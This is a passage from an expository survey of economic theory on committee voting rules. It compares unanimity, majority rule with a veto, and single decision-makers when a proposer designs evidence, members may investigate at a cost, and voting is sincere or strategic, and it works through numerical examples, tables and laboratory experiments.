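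The paradox depends on how strong a single juror's evidence can be. Duggan and Martinelli showed in 2001 that the errors can vanish under unanimity too if there is no limit to how strong a signal can be, because a large enough jury will then contain someone with nearly conclusive evidence of innocence. The paradox also depends on jurors voting without pooling what they know, and Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* answers it by allowing for deliberation and mistrials. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports that many laboratory subjects did vote against their own signals under unanimity, as the theory predicts.

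### Majority rule with a veto

Under unanimity, a member with weak evidence against a project cannot express it in her vote without blocking the project. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose letting each member vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. The project passes if it gets at least k yes votes and no veto, so a no vote withholds support without automatically blocking the project.

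Any one of the members who would lose from the project whether it is good or bad can still veto it, as under unanimity. The other members can vote as they would under majority rule. They don't need to consider how a member with a private objection will vote, because that member's veto stops the project however they vote.

For the jury of twelve, let k be 7. A juror with a sign of innocence votes no, but she has no reason to veto. Her veto would change the outcome only if at least seven of her colleagues had voted to convict. Even if only seven had, there would be seven signs of guilt and five of innocence, including hers, and the odds of guilt would be 16 to 1. She requires only 9 to 1 to convict, so she lets the conviction stand. The error rates are therefore the same as under the seven-vote rule, 0.39% and 1.9%.

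Bouton and colleagues illustrate the gain with three members, equally likely states, a threshold of 1 and signals that are correct two times in three. Solving for the equilibria gives a correct decision 65% of the time under unanimity and 74% under a two-vote rule with a veto, which is the best the three could do by pooling their signals. Bouton and colleagues say the unanimous committee is right about 88% of the time, which matches the ratio of 65% to 74%. They prove that no member would object to switching from unanimity to simple majority with a veto, even after seeing her own signal. For any given accuracy of the signals, some choice of k also makes full use of them, but no single k does so in every case.

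The proof assumes that:

- members without a private objection agree about which projects are good and are equally cautious;
- each receives one of two possible signals, independently given the project's quality;
- there is a clear status quo, which stays in place if the vote fails.

Equal caution matters less than the other conditions. When Bouton and colleagues let three members differ in caution, the veto rule still beat unanimity at every combination of values they computed, and they prove a similar result for large groups. The veto rule's practical advantage also depends on obstacles to honest discussion before the vote, because members who could share their signals freely would have less need to convey them by voting. The rule has another equilibrium, which Bouton and colleagues consider less plausible, in which members treat it exactly like unanimity and gain nothing from it.

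Their main real-world example is the United Nations Security Council. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The Charter's wording suggests a permanent member's abstention also blocks a resolution, but the Council came to treat abstention as a way to express reservations without vetoing. Of the 1,068 resolutions it adopted between 1946 and 1997, 300 lacked explicit support from one or more permanent members.

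### A cautious decision-maker who listens to a committee

Unanimity can still be useful when the committee only advises. In *Voting to persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2024), members receive private signals and vote, and a decision-maker sees every vote before choosing. She agrees with them about which projects are good but needs stronger evidence to approve one. She can't commit to a voting rule in advance, so she approves only if the votes justify it.

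Wong and colleagues prove that the committee can influence the decision-maker if and only if there is an equilibrium in which she approves only after a unanimous yes vote. When she requires more yes votes, an approved project has more endorsements, but each is weaker evidence, because members vote yes on weaker signals when they expect to be pivotal only alongside many other supporters. Under a condition that most common signal distributions satisfy, the additional endorsements more than make up for this weakening. A unanimous vote may therefore be the only result that can persuade a very cautious decision-maker.

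A decision-maker can learn only so much from a unanimous vote. In a large committee that must agree, members vote yes on all but the worst signals. A member at the cutoff is indifferent, so her colleagues' yes votes must be just strong enough to offset a signal close to the worst possible one. If the worst signal is four times as likely for a bad project as for a good one, a unanimous vote leaves the odds that the project is good just short of 4 to 1. A decision-maker who needs odds of at least 4 to 1 will ignore the committee, however large it is.

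This doesn't show that unanimity is the best way to combine information. When signals have limited strength, Wong and colleagues need a rule slightly short of unanimity for a large committee's errors to vanish. Their main result also fails if signals come in a few discrete grades. In one of their examples, with 21 members and four grades of signal, a 19-vote requirement can work for a decision-maker too cautious to be persuaded by a unanimous vote.

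### Fixed information and designed evidence

In the jury models, changing the voting rule changes only how members use the information they already have. Alonso and Câmara argue for unanimity on the grounds that a stricter rule makes the proposer supply better evidence. The jury models leave out this effect because they have no proposer.

Many real committees have both kinds of information. To see how the two interact, consider a project that is good with probability 40%. Three members with a threshold of 1 vote on it, and each has a signal that is correct two times in three. A proposer may run a public test before the members vote. Suppose members with the same signal vote alike, and each votes for what would be best if hers were the deciding vote.

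| | Two votes of three | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| **Members' own signals only** | | |
| Good projects that pass | 74% | 35% |
| Bad projects that pass | 26% | 7% |
| Each member's expected payoff | 0.141 | 0.099 |
| **With the proposer's best public test** | | |
| Good projects that pass | 81% | 100% |
| Bad projects that pass | 29% | 33% |
| Each member's expected payoff | 0.149 | 0.200 |

The jury literature is right that majority rule is better without a proposer, but adding one makes unanimity better. Under unanimity, the proposer runs a test that leaves the members either certain that the project is bad or two-thirds sure that it is good. If they are two-thirds sure, a member who also has an unfavourable signal is exactly 50% sure that the project is good. Her colleagues always approve at that point, so she learns nothing more from their votes, and all three members approve.

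Majority rule makes it harder to persuade members to ignore their own signals. A member is pivotal only if one colleague has voted no, which reveals an unfavourable signal. If her own signal is also unfavourable, she will approve only if the public evidence makes the project 80% likely to be good. The proposer's evidence is that strong for only one project in seven. For the rest, his evidence leaves members believing the project has a one-in-three chance of being good, and they vote on their own signals, so they gain little from his test.

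When the proposer is involved, more bad projects pass under unanimity than under majority rule. Members still do better under unanimity because no good project fails, but a committee that cared more about false approvals would not have a threshold of 1. Unanimity's advantage also depends on the starting belief. At 50%, majority rule still leads, with a payoff of 0.262 against 0.250 for unanimity. Without the proposer, majority rule's lead would be much larger, at 0.241 against 0.150.

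Which description fits a committee may depend on when one looks at it. A stricter rule can't improve the evidence once a jury has retired to consider its verdict, but a prosecutor preparing the next case knows the rule and can investigate accordingly. The persuasion argument is therefore strongest when the rule is a standing one and the proposer returns often, and weakest when the evidence already exists or the proposer has little control over it.

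A proposer may also be only partly able to respond. In an example in Akkar, a lobbyist who can't produce every kind of evidence faces one of two possible decision-makers. The one who is easier to persuade enacts more bad policies but also more good ones, so neither is clearly better. This trade-off never arises if the lobbyist can design any evidence. Researchers have seldom studied the two sides together. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) is about a party that gathers and reports evidence to win everyone's consent. It leaves majority rule to future work and notes that some existing papers on majority rule take the members' information as given.

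### The veto option against a proposer

Bouton and colleagues analyze their rule without a proposer. A two-vote requirement alone would barely restrain a proposer who can send coordinated private messages, but the veto does restrain him, because a member who can veto can always secure a payoff of 0. In any equilibrium, the projects that pass must therefore be worth at least 0 to her given what she knows, which implies the inequality that limits the proposer under unanimity. If the members have no signals of their own, he does no better than under unanimity, however many yes votes the rule requires.

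The three-option rule's advantage over unanimity is less secure. In the example with a 40% chance of a good project, members who use the options as Bouton and colleagues intend never need to veto. The proposer runs the same test as under plain majority rule, and each member gets 0.149, compared with 0.200 under unanimity. The rule lets members act on mildly bad news, which gives the proposer less reason to provide stronger evidence. If members instead used a veto for every no, the rule would work like unanimity and they would get its higher payoff, but Bouton and colleagues consider that equilibrium less credible.

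## The case for one demanding reviewer when members can check for themselves

The jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model receive their signals without effort. On a real committee, somebody has to read the trial data or rerun the analysis. She does the work herself, while all the members benefit from a better decision. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, describe this as a free-rider problem in which each member ignores how her effort benefits her colleagues, so the committee investigates too little.

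### Why members check too little

Suppose three members each have a threshold of doubt of 1, and a project is equally likely to be good or bad. Each can pay 0.1 for a signal that is correct two-thirds of the time. A member deciding alone would buy it, because it would raise her expected payoff from zero to 0.167 before subtracting the 0.1.

Now suppose the three decide by majority, and two of them have bought signals and vote accordingly. The third is pivotal only when those signals disagree, which happens four times in nine. A signal is therefore worth 4/9 × 0.167, or 0.074, to her. That is less than its price, so she doesn't buy it. But her signal would be worth the same amount to each of her colleagues, so its value to the whole committee would be 0.222, more than twice its price.

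Under unanimity, the third member would not take a signal even if it cost almost nothing. She is pivotal when both colleagues have favourable signals, which put the odds that the project is good at 4 to 1. An unfavourable signal of her own would lower them only to 2 to 1, so she would approve anyway.

These problems tend to be worse in larger committees. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) notes that a member's chance of being pivotal under majority rule usually shrinks very quickly as the group grows. Li and Suen cite examples by Mukhopadhaya in which a larger committee makes the correct decision less often than a smaller one. But they also cite Koriyama and Szentes, who find that the loss from having too many members is relatively small.

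Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, looks for a voting rule that both motivates members to gather information and makes good use of it. He proves that a rule close to unanimity can be optimal only if each member's information is accurate enough, whatever the members' preferences and the cost of information. Under unanimity, greater accuracy makes a member more likely to be pivotal when the project is good, because the other members are more likely to all favour it. In a committee of five, the other four all have favourable signals about a good project only 13% of the time if signals are 60% accurate, but 81% of the time if they are 95% accurate. Under majority rule, greater accuracy makes a member less likely to be pivotal, because the other four split evenly 35% of the time at 60% accuracy but only about 1% of the time at 95%.

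Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, proposes that the committee commit in advance to a slightly tougher standard for the option it initially favours than the evidence will justify. If members lean towards approval, they mainly worry about rejecting good projects. A tougher standard for approval makes that mistake more likely, so each member has more reason to gather evidence to prevent it. A small departure from the ideal standard does almost no harm, because it changes the decision only when the committee is nearly indifferent. Li and Suen add that larger committees should depart further from the ideal standard, since free-riding is worse there, but that too large a departure reduces effort again.

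Members who lean against a project, as they do in most persuasion models, would need a slightly lower bar for approval, so this is not a general argument for strict approval rules.

Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, lets a designer choose both the committee's members and its voting rule. The best committee uses unanimity, but only one moderately biased member acts as the decisive voter. The others are extremely opposed to her and provide information.

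### A proposer facing members who can investigate

Persico's result counts against rules close to unanimity, while Alonso and Câmara prefer unanimity because it makes a proposer supply better evidence. Akkar points out that Persico's model has no proposer and that members in Alonso and Câmara's model cannot investigate. His own model has a proposer and members who can investigate.

The proposer first runs a public test of his choice. Each member then decides whether to investigate further, privately and at her own expense, and all vote at the same time. The members agree that good projects should pass and bad ones should fail, but they differ in how much doubt they will tolerate and possibly in their costs of investigating. Almost any voting mechanism is allowed, as long as some combination of votes guarantees approval and another guarantees rejection. It may weight members unequally, offer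 them more options than yes and no, or approve a project with some probability.

Akkar proves that the committee should let its most demanding member decide alone. This is the member who would have to be surest that a project is good before approving it without investigating. No other mechanism blocks fewer good projects, approves fewer bad ones or gives any member lower investigation costs.

The committee with thresholds of doubt 4, 2 and 1 and a 30% chance of a good project shows how this works. In Akkar's model, the cost of an investigation depends on how far it is likely to move a member's belief. Suppose it is κ times the variance of the belief she ends up with. A member who decides alone then investigates if her belief is within

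(1 + ℓ)/(4κ)

of her cutoff for approval, ℓ/(1 + ℓ). Her investigation moves her belief to one end of this range or the other. With κ = 12.5, the strictest member investigates at beliefs between 70% and 90%. At exactly 80%, she would gain nothing by approving or rejecting at once. An investigation costs her 0.125 and has an even chance of raising her belief to 90%, where approval is worth 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. Its expected benefit is therefore 0.25, twice its cost.

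A proposer who faced her alone could use a test whose favourable result left her 80% sure, as he would if she could not investigate. That result would occur 37.5% of the time, but she would then investigate and approve only half of those projects, or 18.75% of the total. If the favourable result instead leaves her 90% sure, it occurs 33.3% of the time and she approves at once. He therefore does best by giving her enough evidence that she doesn't need to investigate.

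| Threshold of the member who decides alone | Beliefs at which she investigates | Probability of approval | Bad projects that pass | Bad projects that pass if she cannot investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% to 90% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 60.7% to 72.7% | 41.3% | 16.1% | 21.4% |
| 1 | 46% to 54% | 55.6% | 36.5% | 42.9% |

When the strictest member decides, the expected payoffs of the members with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 are 0.167, 0.233 and 0.267, compared with 0, 0.15 and 0.225 if nobody could investigate. All three benefit from the strictest member's ability to investigate, although she never uses it.

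A less strict member can be the most demanding if investigating costs her less. If investigating cost the member with threshold 2 a quarter as much as it costs the others, she would investigate at any belief between about 43% and 91%. The proposer would have to leave her about 91% sure, so the committee should let her decide.

### Why no other mechanism does better

When the most demanding member decides alone, every good project passes and nobody investigates. Another mechanism could improve on this only by passing fewer bad projects, and so fewer in total. Akkar proves that no mechanism passes fewer projects overall.

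Under any mechanism, the proposer can run the test he would use for the most demanding member. In the example, a favourable result leaves everyone 90% sure. Investigating after that helps a member only because bad news might let her avoid a loss. If she decided alone, she could stop the project and avoid the whole loss. On a committee, her vote may only reduce the probability of approval from 1 to some number d, so she avoids only a share 1 − d of the loss for the same cost. At 90%, no member would investigate even if she decided alone, so none has a reason to investigate on a committee if she expects her colleagues not to. They all vote for approval, and the proposer wins at least 33.3% of the time.

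Under some approval rules, he can do better with weaker evidence. If two votes are enough, he can stop at 72.7%, because the members with thresholds 2 and 1 will then approve without investigating. The project passes 41.3% of the time, and the strictest member expects to lose about 0.15.

Other rules do not make up for weaker evidence from the proposer by encouraging members to investigate more. The proposer can always prevent the extra investigation by running the more convincing test, and he runs a different one only if it wins him more approvals. Akkar also proves that no mechanism gives the proposer a reason to provide more evidence than the most demanding member would get alone.

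### The limits of the result

The model allows only public evidence, but Akkar argues that private messages would not change the result. A lone decision-maker is unaffected by whether others see her evidence, and under any other mechanism the proposer can still show everyone the test that would persuade that decision-maker.

Whether members agree about which projects are good matters more. Suppose the members with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 have unrelated concerns, each project has a 30% chance of being good for any given member, and nobody can investigate. If the strictest member decides alone, she approves 37.5% of projects on evidence about her own concern. The other two then expect to lose 0.41 and 0.15 respectively, while a veto would ensure that neither expects a loss.

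The proposer must also be able to run the test that the most demanding member requires. In Akkar's example, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and neither of the two members finds it worthwhile to investigate. One member must be at least 80% sure that the project is good to approve it, and the other at least 60%. The proposer has only two tests. The first leaves the members either 20% or 80% sure that the project is good, and the second leaves them either certain that it is bad or 60% sure that it is good. If the stricter member decides, the proposer uses the first test, and 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones pass. If the more lenient member decides, the proposer uses the second, and all good projects and two-thirds of bad ones pass. Both members still prefer the stricter one to decide. The lenient member, whose threshold of doubt is 1.5, expects to gain 0.25 if the stricter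 member decides and nothing if she decides herself.

Akkar assumes that the committee plays the equilibrium the proposer likes best, in which nobody investigates because nobody expects anyone else to. A member who expects her colleagues to investigate might want to do so too, since their votes would then reflect facts she doesn't know. In *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese finds that in large majority elections, one voter's effort to become informed can increase another's incentive to do the same. Committees whose members expect each other to investigate might therefore do better than the theorem suggests.

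The theorem covers only simultaneous votes. *Costly Expertise*, whose model has no outside proposer, finds that it is best to consult at most two experts, one after the other, and to collect the second signal only some of the time.

A single reviewer is also easier for a proposer to bribe. In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, whoever sets up the committee adds members, each with a decisive vote, until influencing them all costs the outsider too much. The additional members contribute no information. For settings where bribery is not a concern, *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* (Ghosh, Postl and Roy, 2017) finds that small committees do well. In its model, a biased expert tries to persuade members who share the same interests, have private information and vote by majority. One member is best if the expert's bias is small, and the best number never exceeds five.

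### When reading the proposer's evidence is costly

In Akkar's model, members learn the proposer's evidence at no cost and bear a cost only for their own investigations. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, assume that reading the proposer's evidence takes effort. The proposer decides which members receive a detailed report. A member who reads it bears a cost c and learns for certain whether the project is good for her, while a member without a report can rely only on her initial belief and on what her colleagues do.

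A member with threshold of doubt ℓ is willing to read the report when the probability she assigns to the project being good is between c and 1 − c/ℓ. She rejects the project unread if her probability is below that range and approves it unread if it is above. With ℓ = 1 and c = 0.2, the range runs from 20% to 80%. A member who is between 50% and 80% sure would like to read the report, but the proposer doesn't give it to her because she will approve without it.

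Suppose a committee has two members, a pessimist who thinks a project has a 15% chance of being good for her and a moderate who thinks it has a 25% chance of being good for her. Every project that is good for the pessimist is also good for the moderate, so out of 100 projects, 15 are good for both, 10 are good only for the moderate and 75 are good for neither.

If the pessimist decides alone, nothing passes. Reading the report would let her approve the 15 good projects, but the reading cost of 0.2 exceeds her expected gain of 0.15. If the moderate joins the committee and both must agree, the proposer gives the report only to the moderate. She reads it because she expects to gain 0.25, and she approves 25 projects. Of those, 15 are good for the pessimist, so the moderate's approval makes the pessimist 60% sure that a project is good for her, and she approves it without reading. Adding a second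 veto raises the proposer's success rate from zero to 25%. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

They use the same idea to show that two randomly chosen members can approve more often than one. Suppose half the potential members are like the moderate and half like the pessimist, and any member will follow a moderate who has read the report and approved. A lone member approves 12.5% of the time. A committee of two contains at least one moderate 75% of the time, so it approves 18.75% of the time, even though either member can veto.

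The most enthusiastic reader isn't always the best one for the proposer. If the moderate's initial belief were 35% instead of 25%, and she still liked every project that is good for the pessimist, only 15 of every 35 projects she approved would be good for the pessimist. That 43% is too low for the pessimist to follow her, so the project would never pass. In larger committees with similarly nested interests, the best reader is the member Caillaud and Tirole call the informational pivot. She is the member most favourable to the project among those who are willing to read the report and whose endorsement would persuade the member whose vote the proposer still needs.

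In Bardhi and Guo's model, the proposer never benefits from another member under unanimity. They attribute the difference to the cost of investigation and the proposer's control over accuracy. In the same two-member example, if evidence costs nothing to read and can have any accuracy, the proposer can persuade the pessimist on her own with a test that passes all 15 projects that are good for her and 15 that are bad for her.

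| Probability of approval | Pessimist alone | Moderate alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading costs 0.2 and reveals everything | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Evidence is free and can have any accuracy | 30% | 50% | 30% |

When reading the evidence takes no effort, whatever persuades both members would also persuade either of them alone. When reading takes effort, the pessimist may reject a project because she doesn't think the report is worth her time. If a colleague reads it, she no longer has that reason to reject the project.

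Reading costs also weaken the case for giving sole authority to the member who is hardest to persuade. If the pessimist decides alone, she does not read and no project passes, good or bad, so both members get zero. If the moderate reads for both of them, each expects to gain 0.05. The committee still needs only one reader, but it must choose a member who is willing to read.

### Keeping members unsure who has read the report

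A member who rubber-stamps often has more confidence in her colleague's approval than she needs to follow it, and the proposer can exploit this. Suppose two members each think a project has a 40% chance of being good for them, and a project that is good for one is good for the other 80% of the time. Their costs and thresholds are as before. If one always reads the report and the other always follows her, the project passes 40% of the time.

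The proposer can instead choose at random who reads, and sometimes ask nobody to. Out of 1,600 projects, he might give the report to the first member for 500, to the second for another 500 and to neither for the remaining 600. Each member knows only whether she has received the report herself. When the first member has no report, there are two possibilities:

- Her colleague has read it. This applies to 500 projects, of which the colleague approves 200. Of those, 160 are good for the first member and 40 are bad.
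- Nobody has read it. All 600 of these projects pass if she approves, and 240 are good for her and 360 are bad.

Altogether, 400 are good for her and 400 are bad, so she is just willing to approve. The project passes 62.5% of the time. Each member's expected payoff is about 0.06, compared with 0.2 for the reader and 0.24 for her colleague under the fixed arrangement.

Caillaud and Tirole call this constructive ambiguity. It works only if members don't compare instructions before the vote, because two members who discovered that neither had a report would both reject the project.

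## What changes if members vote on their own evidence alone

Alonso and Câmara's argument for unanimity holds for both sincere and strategic members because all the evidence is public. When messages are private, whether members consider what their colleagues' votes imply affects how much protection an approval rule gives, and sometimes whether a safeguard works.

*Social Media and Democracy* (2022) gives one reason to expect sincere voting. Its voters get some satisfaction from voting for the right option, and they do not expect their votes to decide the election. That expectation fits a large electorate better than a committee of three, where one vote often decides the outcome. Committee members might still vote sincerely because the pivotal inference does not occur to them. Laboratory experiments could test this.

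### Two votes out of three

In an example from Kerman and colleagues, a government wants a committee of three to approve a ban on cars on certain days of the year. Two votes are enough. The ban is good for society with probability 30%, and each member approves if she is at least 50% sure that it is good, so her threshold of doubt is 1. If all three are sincere, 1,000 such proposals would fare as follows:

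| Evidence | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public study | 300 | 300 | 60% |
| Independent private studies | 300 | 276 | 58% |
| Coordinated private messages | 300 | 450 | 75% |

The public study favours every good proposal and three in seven bad ones. This is the best test for a single decision-maker. In the second case, each member privately receives her own study of the same accuracy. A bad proposal then passes if at least two of the three studies favour it, which happens with probability 3 × (3/7)² × 4/7 + (3/7)³, or about 39%.

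In the third case, the government hires an honest economist and a partisan one. The honest economist reports the truth to one member chosen at random. The partisan reports to the other two, and recommends every good proposal and 9 in 14 of the bad ones. So 450 of the 700 bad proposals get two favourable reports. The third member knows that these proposals are bad, but her colleagues outvote her.

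A member cannot tell which economist a favourable report came from. She receives one for all 300 good proposals and for 300 of the 450 bad ones, so when she sees one she is exactly 50% sure that the proposal is good, and she approves it. Each member breaks even with the public study, but expects to lose 0.15 when the government uses the two economists.

### The swing voter's curse

A strategic member would not follow these reports. When the proposal is good, both her colleagues also receive favourable reports, so it passes without her vote. When it is bad and she receives a favourable report, exactly one colleague does too, so her vote decides the outcome. Her yes vote can therefore change the outcome only by passing a bad proposal.

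In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions. A company that wins an oil lease learns that its rivals valued the lease less, so its own estimate was probably too high. Likewise, a voter whose vote decides an election learns something from the others' even split.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative, and at least one voter knows which is better. The rest are 90% sure that the status quo is better. If all the uninformed voters vote for the status quo, one of them can be decisive only when the informed voters have backed the alternative, which means the alternative is better. She should therefore vote for the alternative, even though she thinks it is probably worse. But if all the uninformed voters did that, each would want to switch back. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's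 solution is for the uninformed voters to abstain and let the informed voters decide. This does not help a committee that needs a fixed number of yes votes, because abstaining there has the same effect as voting no.

If members respond strategically to the two economists' reports, in one equilibrium two members follow their reports and the third always votes no. Each follower is pivotal for all 300 good proposals and for the 150 bad ones on which both followers receive favourable reports, so she is right to approve. After a favourable report, the third member is pivotal only when the proposal is bad, so she is right to refuse. The ban passes 45% of the time instead of 75%, and each member expects to gain 0.15 instead of losing 0.15. The committee does better because its members consider when their votes are pivotal, and the government designed its messages for members who don't.

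### When sincere voting must also be an equilibrium

A proposer who expects strategic members would design different messages. *Persuading sincere and strategic voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2024) notes that the proposer's best equilibrium is one in which every member votes to approve regardless of the message she receives. Kerman, Herings and Karos find this unappealing, so they require sincere voting to be an equilibrium, meaning that no member could do better by voting differently if her colleagues vote sincerely.

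The proposer does best by persuading one more member than he needs. If a project requires k votes, he sends "approve" to everyone when it is good. When it is bad, he sends "approve" either to k + 1 members or to nobody. No member is ever pivotal, so the swing voter's curse disappears. However, members have only a weak incentive to vote sincerely, since doing so is optimal only because no single vote can change the outcome.

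When approval takes two votes out of three, including one extra member means including the whole committee, so the government is back to the public study and its 60%. Kerman and colleagues find another way to reach the same figure. The government can send "approve" to exactly two members for each of the 300 good proposals and for 300 of the bad ones. A member who receives it is then always pivotal, and the proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, so she is willing to approve.

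### How protection rises with the number of votes

With sincere members, the proposer's limit under any approval rule follows from counting messages. Let q be the share of bad projects that one member would tolerate if she decided alone, which is p/((1 − p)ℓ). If all n members are identical, each can receive "approve" for at most a share q of the bad projects. On average, the proposer can therefore send at most nq "approve" messages per bad project. A bad project needs at least k of them to pass, so the share of bad projects that pass is at most

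min(1, (n/k) × q).

The proposer reaches this limit by sending "approve" to exactly k members, chosen at random each time, whenever he wants a bad project to pass. If sincere voting must also be an equilibrium and k is less than n, he must send "approve" to k + 1 members instead, so k + 1 replaces k in the formula.

The next table shows the results of these formulas for ten members with a threshold of 1 and a 30% chance of a good project, so q is 3/7. The last column gives the proposer's best result against strategic members. Every good project passes in the other columns, and nearly every one passes in the last.

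| Votes needed out of 10 | Bad projects that pass: public evidence | Private messages, sincere members | Private messages, sincere voting also an equilibrium | Private messages, strategic members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42.9% | 71.4% | 61.2% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 42.9% | 53.6% | 47.6% | Almost 100% |
| 9 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 42.9% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

Each additional vote required for approval protects sincere members a little more. Each sincere member expects to lose 0.2 under a six-vote rule and 0.03 under a nine-vote rule, and to break even under unanimity. Going from nine votes to ten therefore helps sincere members little, although it is the only change that helps strategic members. If unanimity is impractical, a committee has good reason to adopt a nine-vote rule when its members are sincere, but not when they are strategic and play the equilibrium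 the proposer likes best.

The reason is surplus votes. Every bad project for which a sincere member receives "approve" makes that recommendation less convincing to her, whether or not her vote is needed. She will tolerate only so many of them, so the proposer wastes some of that tolerance whenever he persuades more members than the rule requires. Surplus votes don't have this drawback with strategic members, who consider only the cases where their votes decide the outcome.

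For sincere members, only the ratio of n to k matters. Enlarging the committee makes it no safer if the required share of votes stays the same, and makes it less safe if the required number of votes stays fixed. With the same project, ten sincere members under a four-vote rule would approve everything. In a very large committee under simple majority rule, 86% of bad projects would pass. Requiring sincere voting to be an equilibrium would make almost no difference there, since one extra member is a tiny share of the total. Heese and Lauermann (2025) find no such ceiling on persuasion when the voters in a large majority election are strategic, and the persuader does not need detailed knowledge of the voters' preferences or the voting rule.

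When members differ in caution, the strict ones limit how far the proposer can spread his messages. For the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1, a 30% chance of a good project means that 700 out of 1,000 projects are bad, of which the members would tolerate 75, 150 and 300. Under a two-vote rule, the proposer can get 150 bad projects approved by pairing the most lenient member with the middle one, and another 75 by pairing the most lenient with the strictest. With the 300 good projects, 525 pass, or 52.5%, compared with 45% when the evidence is public.

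Private messages can help a persuader much more when sincere voters want different things. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) constructs a majority election with seven voters and three possible states. The persuader always wins it with private messages but never with public evidence, because no single announcement can persuade four of the voters at once.

### Unequal votes and vetoes

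Similar reasoning explains why Kerman and Tenev found that, if members vote sincerely and share the same standard of proof, public evidence is the proposer's best choice exactly when somebody holds a veto. A veto holder must approve every project that passes, so bad projects can pass no more often than she would tolerate if she decided alone, and a public test already achieves that rate. If nobody has a veto, no member belongs to every winning coalition, so the proposer can rotate among coalitions and have each member approve only some of the bad projects that pass.

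In their shareholder example, where an acquisition needs four votes out of seven, the chief executive's best chance of approval depends on how the votes are divided:

| Votes held by each shareholder | Best chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 66.7% |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 88.9% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 91.7% |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 83.3% |

Spreading the votes more evenly can therefore make the shareholders worse off, because more unprofitable acquisitions pass when the approval rate is higher. But it can also make the chief executive worse off. If the shareholder with three votes in the second row gives one to a shareholder who has only one, the result is the last row. The shareholder who still has a single vote can no longer turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so the chief executive has fewer coalitions to rotate among.

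Kerman and Tenev apply the result to the United Nations Security Council. The five permanent members can veto substantive decisions, so a lobbyist gains nothing by approaching sincere members privately on these questions. Private messages can help on procedural votes, where there is no veto.

When sincere voting must be an equilibrium, a veto still makes public evidence optimal, but public evidence can also be optimal when nobody has a veto. Suppose one shareholder has two votes, three others have one each, and approval takes three votes. Nobody has a veto, and private messages to sincere shareholders succeed 88.9% of the time. The only winning coalition in which no single shareholder is pivotal is all four together, so requiring equilibrium lowers the chief executive's success rate to 66.7%, the same as with public evidence.

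Kerman and Tenev also extend their result to members with different initial beliefs, which has the same effect as giving them different thresholds. But the extended result depends on which member holds the veto. In the committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1, the most lenient member belongs to every coalition in the scheme that passes 525 projects under a two-vote rule. Giving her a veto would leave the scheme intact, and private messages would still beat public evidence by 52.5% to 45%. Giving a veto to either of the other two, who are harder to persuade, would remove the advantage.

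### When pivotal reasoning hurts under unanimity

Bardhi and Guo's finding that independent studies give a unanimity committee no protection applies only to strategic members. Sincere members can do much better.

The committee with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each member privately receives an independent study, and the proposer makes each study as lax as its reader would accept if she decided alone. The studies pass 3/28, 3/14 and 3/7 of bad projects. If the members are sincere, a bad project must get past all three, which happens with probability

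3/28 × 3/14 × 3/7 = 27/2,744, or about 1%.

The total probability of approval is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0098, or 30.7%, and no other set of independent studies would give the proposer a higher one. If members vote strategically, he can use less strict studies and raise the probability to 37.5%.

| | Sincere members | Strategic members |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Probability of a false approval | 0.7% | 7.5% |
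| Expected payoff, threshold 4 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Expected payoff, threshold 2 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Expected payoff, threshold 1 | 0.29 | 0.225 |

Sincere members each require enough evidence to satisfy themselves, so the three separate checks together require far more evidence than any one member needs. The effect grows with the size of the committee. With ten identical sincere members, a threshold of 1 and independent studies, about 0.02% of bad projects would pass under unanimity, compared with 42.9% if the members were strategic.

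In the committee of three, this protection disappears if any two members are strategic, and the proposer gets his 37.5% again. If only the strictest member is sincere, for example, the proposer gives her the study she would require if she were deciding alone. He gives her colleagues no information, and they approve whatever she approves.

Sincere voting also changes the results under individual evidence. When members vote strategically in Bardhi and Guo's example with thresholds 41, 40 and 39, the strictest member's two colleagues follow weak tests and gain nothing. Sincere colleagues would reject on such weak evidence, so the proposer would have to give each member a test that let through fewer than 1% of the projects that are bad for her. His success rate would fall from 24.9% to 24.0%. All three members would then expect to gain about 0.24, so the two who gained nothing as strategic voters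 would benefit most from ignoring what their colleagues' votes imply.

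## Laboratory evidence on pivotal reasoning

Researchers can learn little from real committees about whether members reason about being pivotal. Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) point out that the theory's predictions depend on exactly what each member knows, and that juries vote in private. Researchers have therefore tested the theory on students, who vote on the contents of a jar in return for small payments.

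In the standard task, a computer picks one of two jars at random. In one jar 70% of the balls are blue, and in the other 70% are red. Each member of a group privately sees one ball from the chosen jar, and the group then votes on which jar it is. Everyone earns more if the group is right. Choosing the mostly blue jar corresponds to approving a project, so a blue ball is a favourable signal and a red ball an unfavourable one. Both kinds of mistake cost the same, so every member has a threshold of doubt of 1.

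### Approving against one's own signal

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, reports the first test of unanimity, run with 48 Caltech students in groups of three or six. The students tended to follow their signals under majority rule, but under unanimity many voted to approve after an unfavourable signal, which a sincere member would never do.

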